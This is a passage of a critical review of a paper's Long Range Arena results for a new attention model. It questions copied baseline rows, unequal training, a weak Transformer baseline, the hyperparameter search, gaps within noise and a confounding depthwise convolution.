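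**Which rows are new runs?** The rows for local attention, the Linear Transformer, Performer, Longformer and BigBird match the 2020 leaderboard to two decimal places on every task, so they are almost certainly copied from it, although the paper describes a comparison with matched compute and training. The Transformer's row differs from the 2020 one.

The Retrieval scores suggest that the models did not all train for equally long. Seven models score between 53% and 60% and eleven between 77% and 83%, with none in between. All five copied rows are in the low group, where the original training covered barely one pass through the data. The new model's 81.02% is best compared with the high group, where it ranks fourth.

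A fair comparison checks the main baseline against results from other groups. Other groups have trained Transformers from scratch to averages of 64.98% and 72.19% on the Long Range Arena (LRA) tasks, using rotary encoding and different settings. The new model's 7.30-point lead is over an ordinary Transformer trained with the official LRA recipe, which the researchers kept on purpose, so it doesn't show that the new attention is more accurate than well-trained ordinary attention.

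**Which tasks produce the lead?** The Image task accounts for 69% of the lead over the Transformer, and the Text task accounts for nearly all the rest. The two models are within a point of each other on the other three tasks.

**Did the new model get a larger search?** The researchers tried seven sizes for the new model's learned component on Image. Accuracy ranged from 59.15% to 64.32%, and the main table reports the highest. The paper describes no similar search for the baselines. Picking the best size can't explain the lead on Image, because even the worst of the seven beats LOTFormer by 5 points and the Transformer by 20.

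**Are the gaps larger than the noise?** The table gives no seeds or standard deviations. The new model scores best on three tasks, but it leads the runner-up by only 0.23 points on ListOps and 0.35 on Text. Sampling error alone gives those gaps standard errors of about 1.5 and 0.4 points, so both are ties. The 10-point lead on Image is far larger than the sampling error.

**Does anything else differ between the models?** One ablation holds "DWC" fixed, which probably stands for depthwise convolution, a small filter over neighbouring positions. If the new model includes one and the Transformer doesn't, the comparison changes two components at once. This matters on Image, where Tay and colleagues raised a Transformer's score by 33 points by adding a small convolution. The convolution isn't sufficient on its own, since a version with fixed features instead of learned ones scored only 35.72%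 in the same ablation. Running the ordinary Transformer with the same convolution would show how much of the Image lead comes from the new attention.
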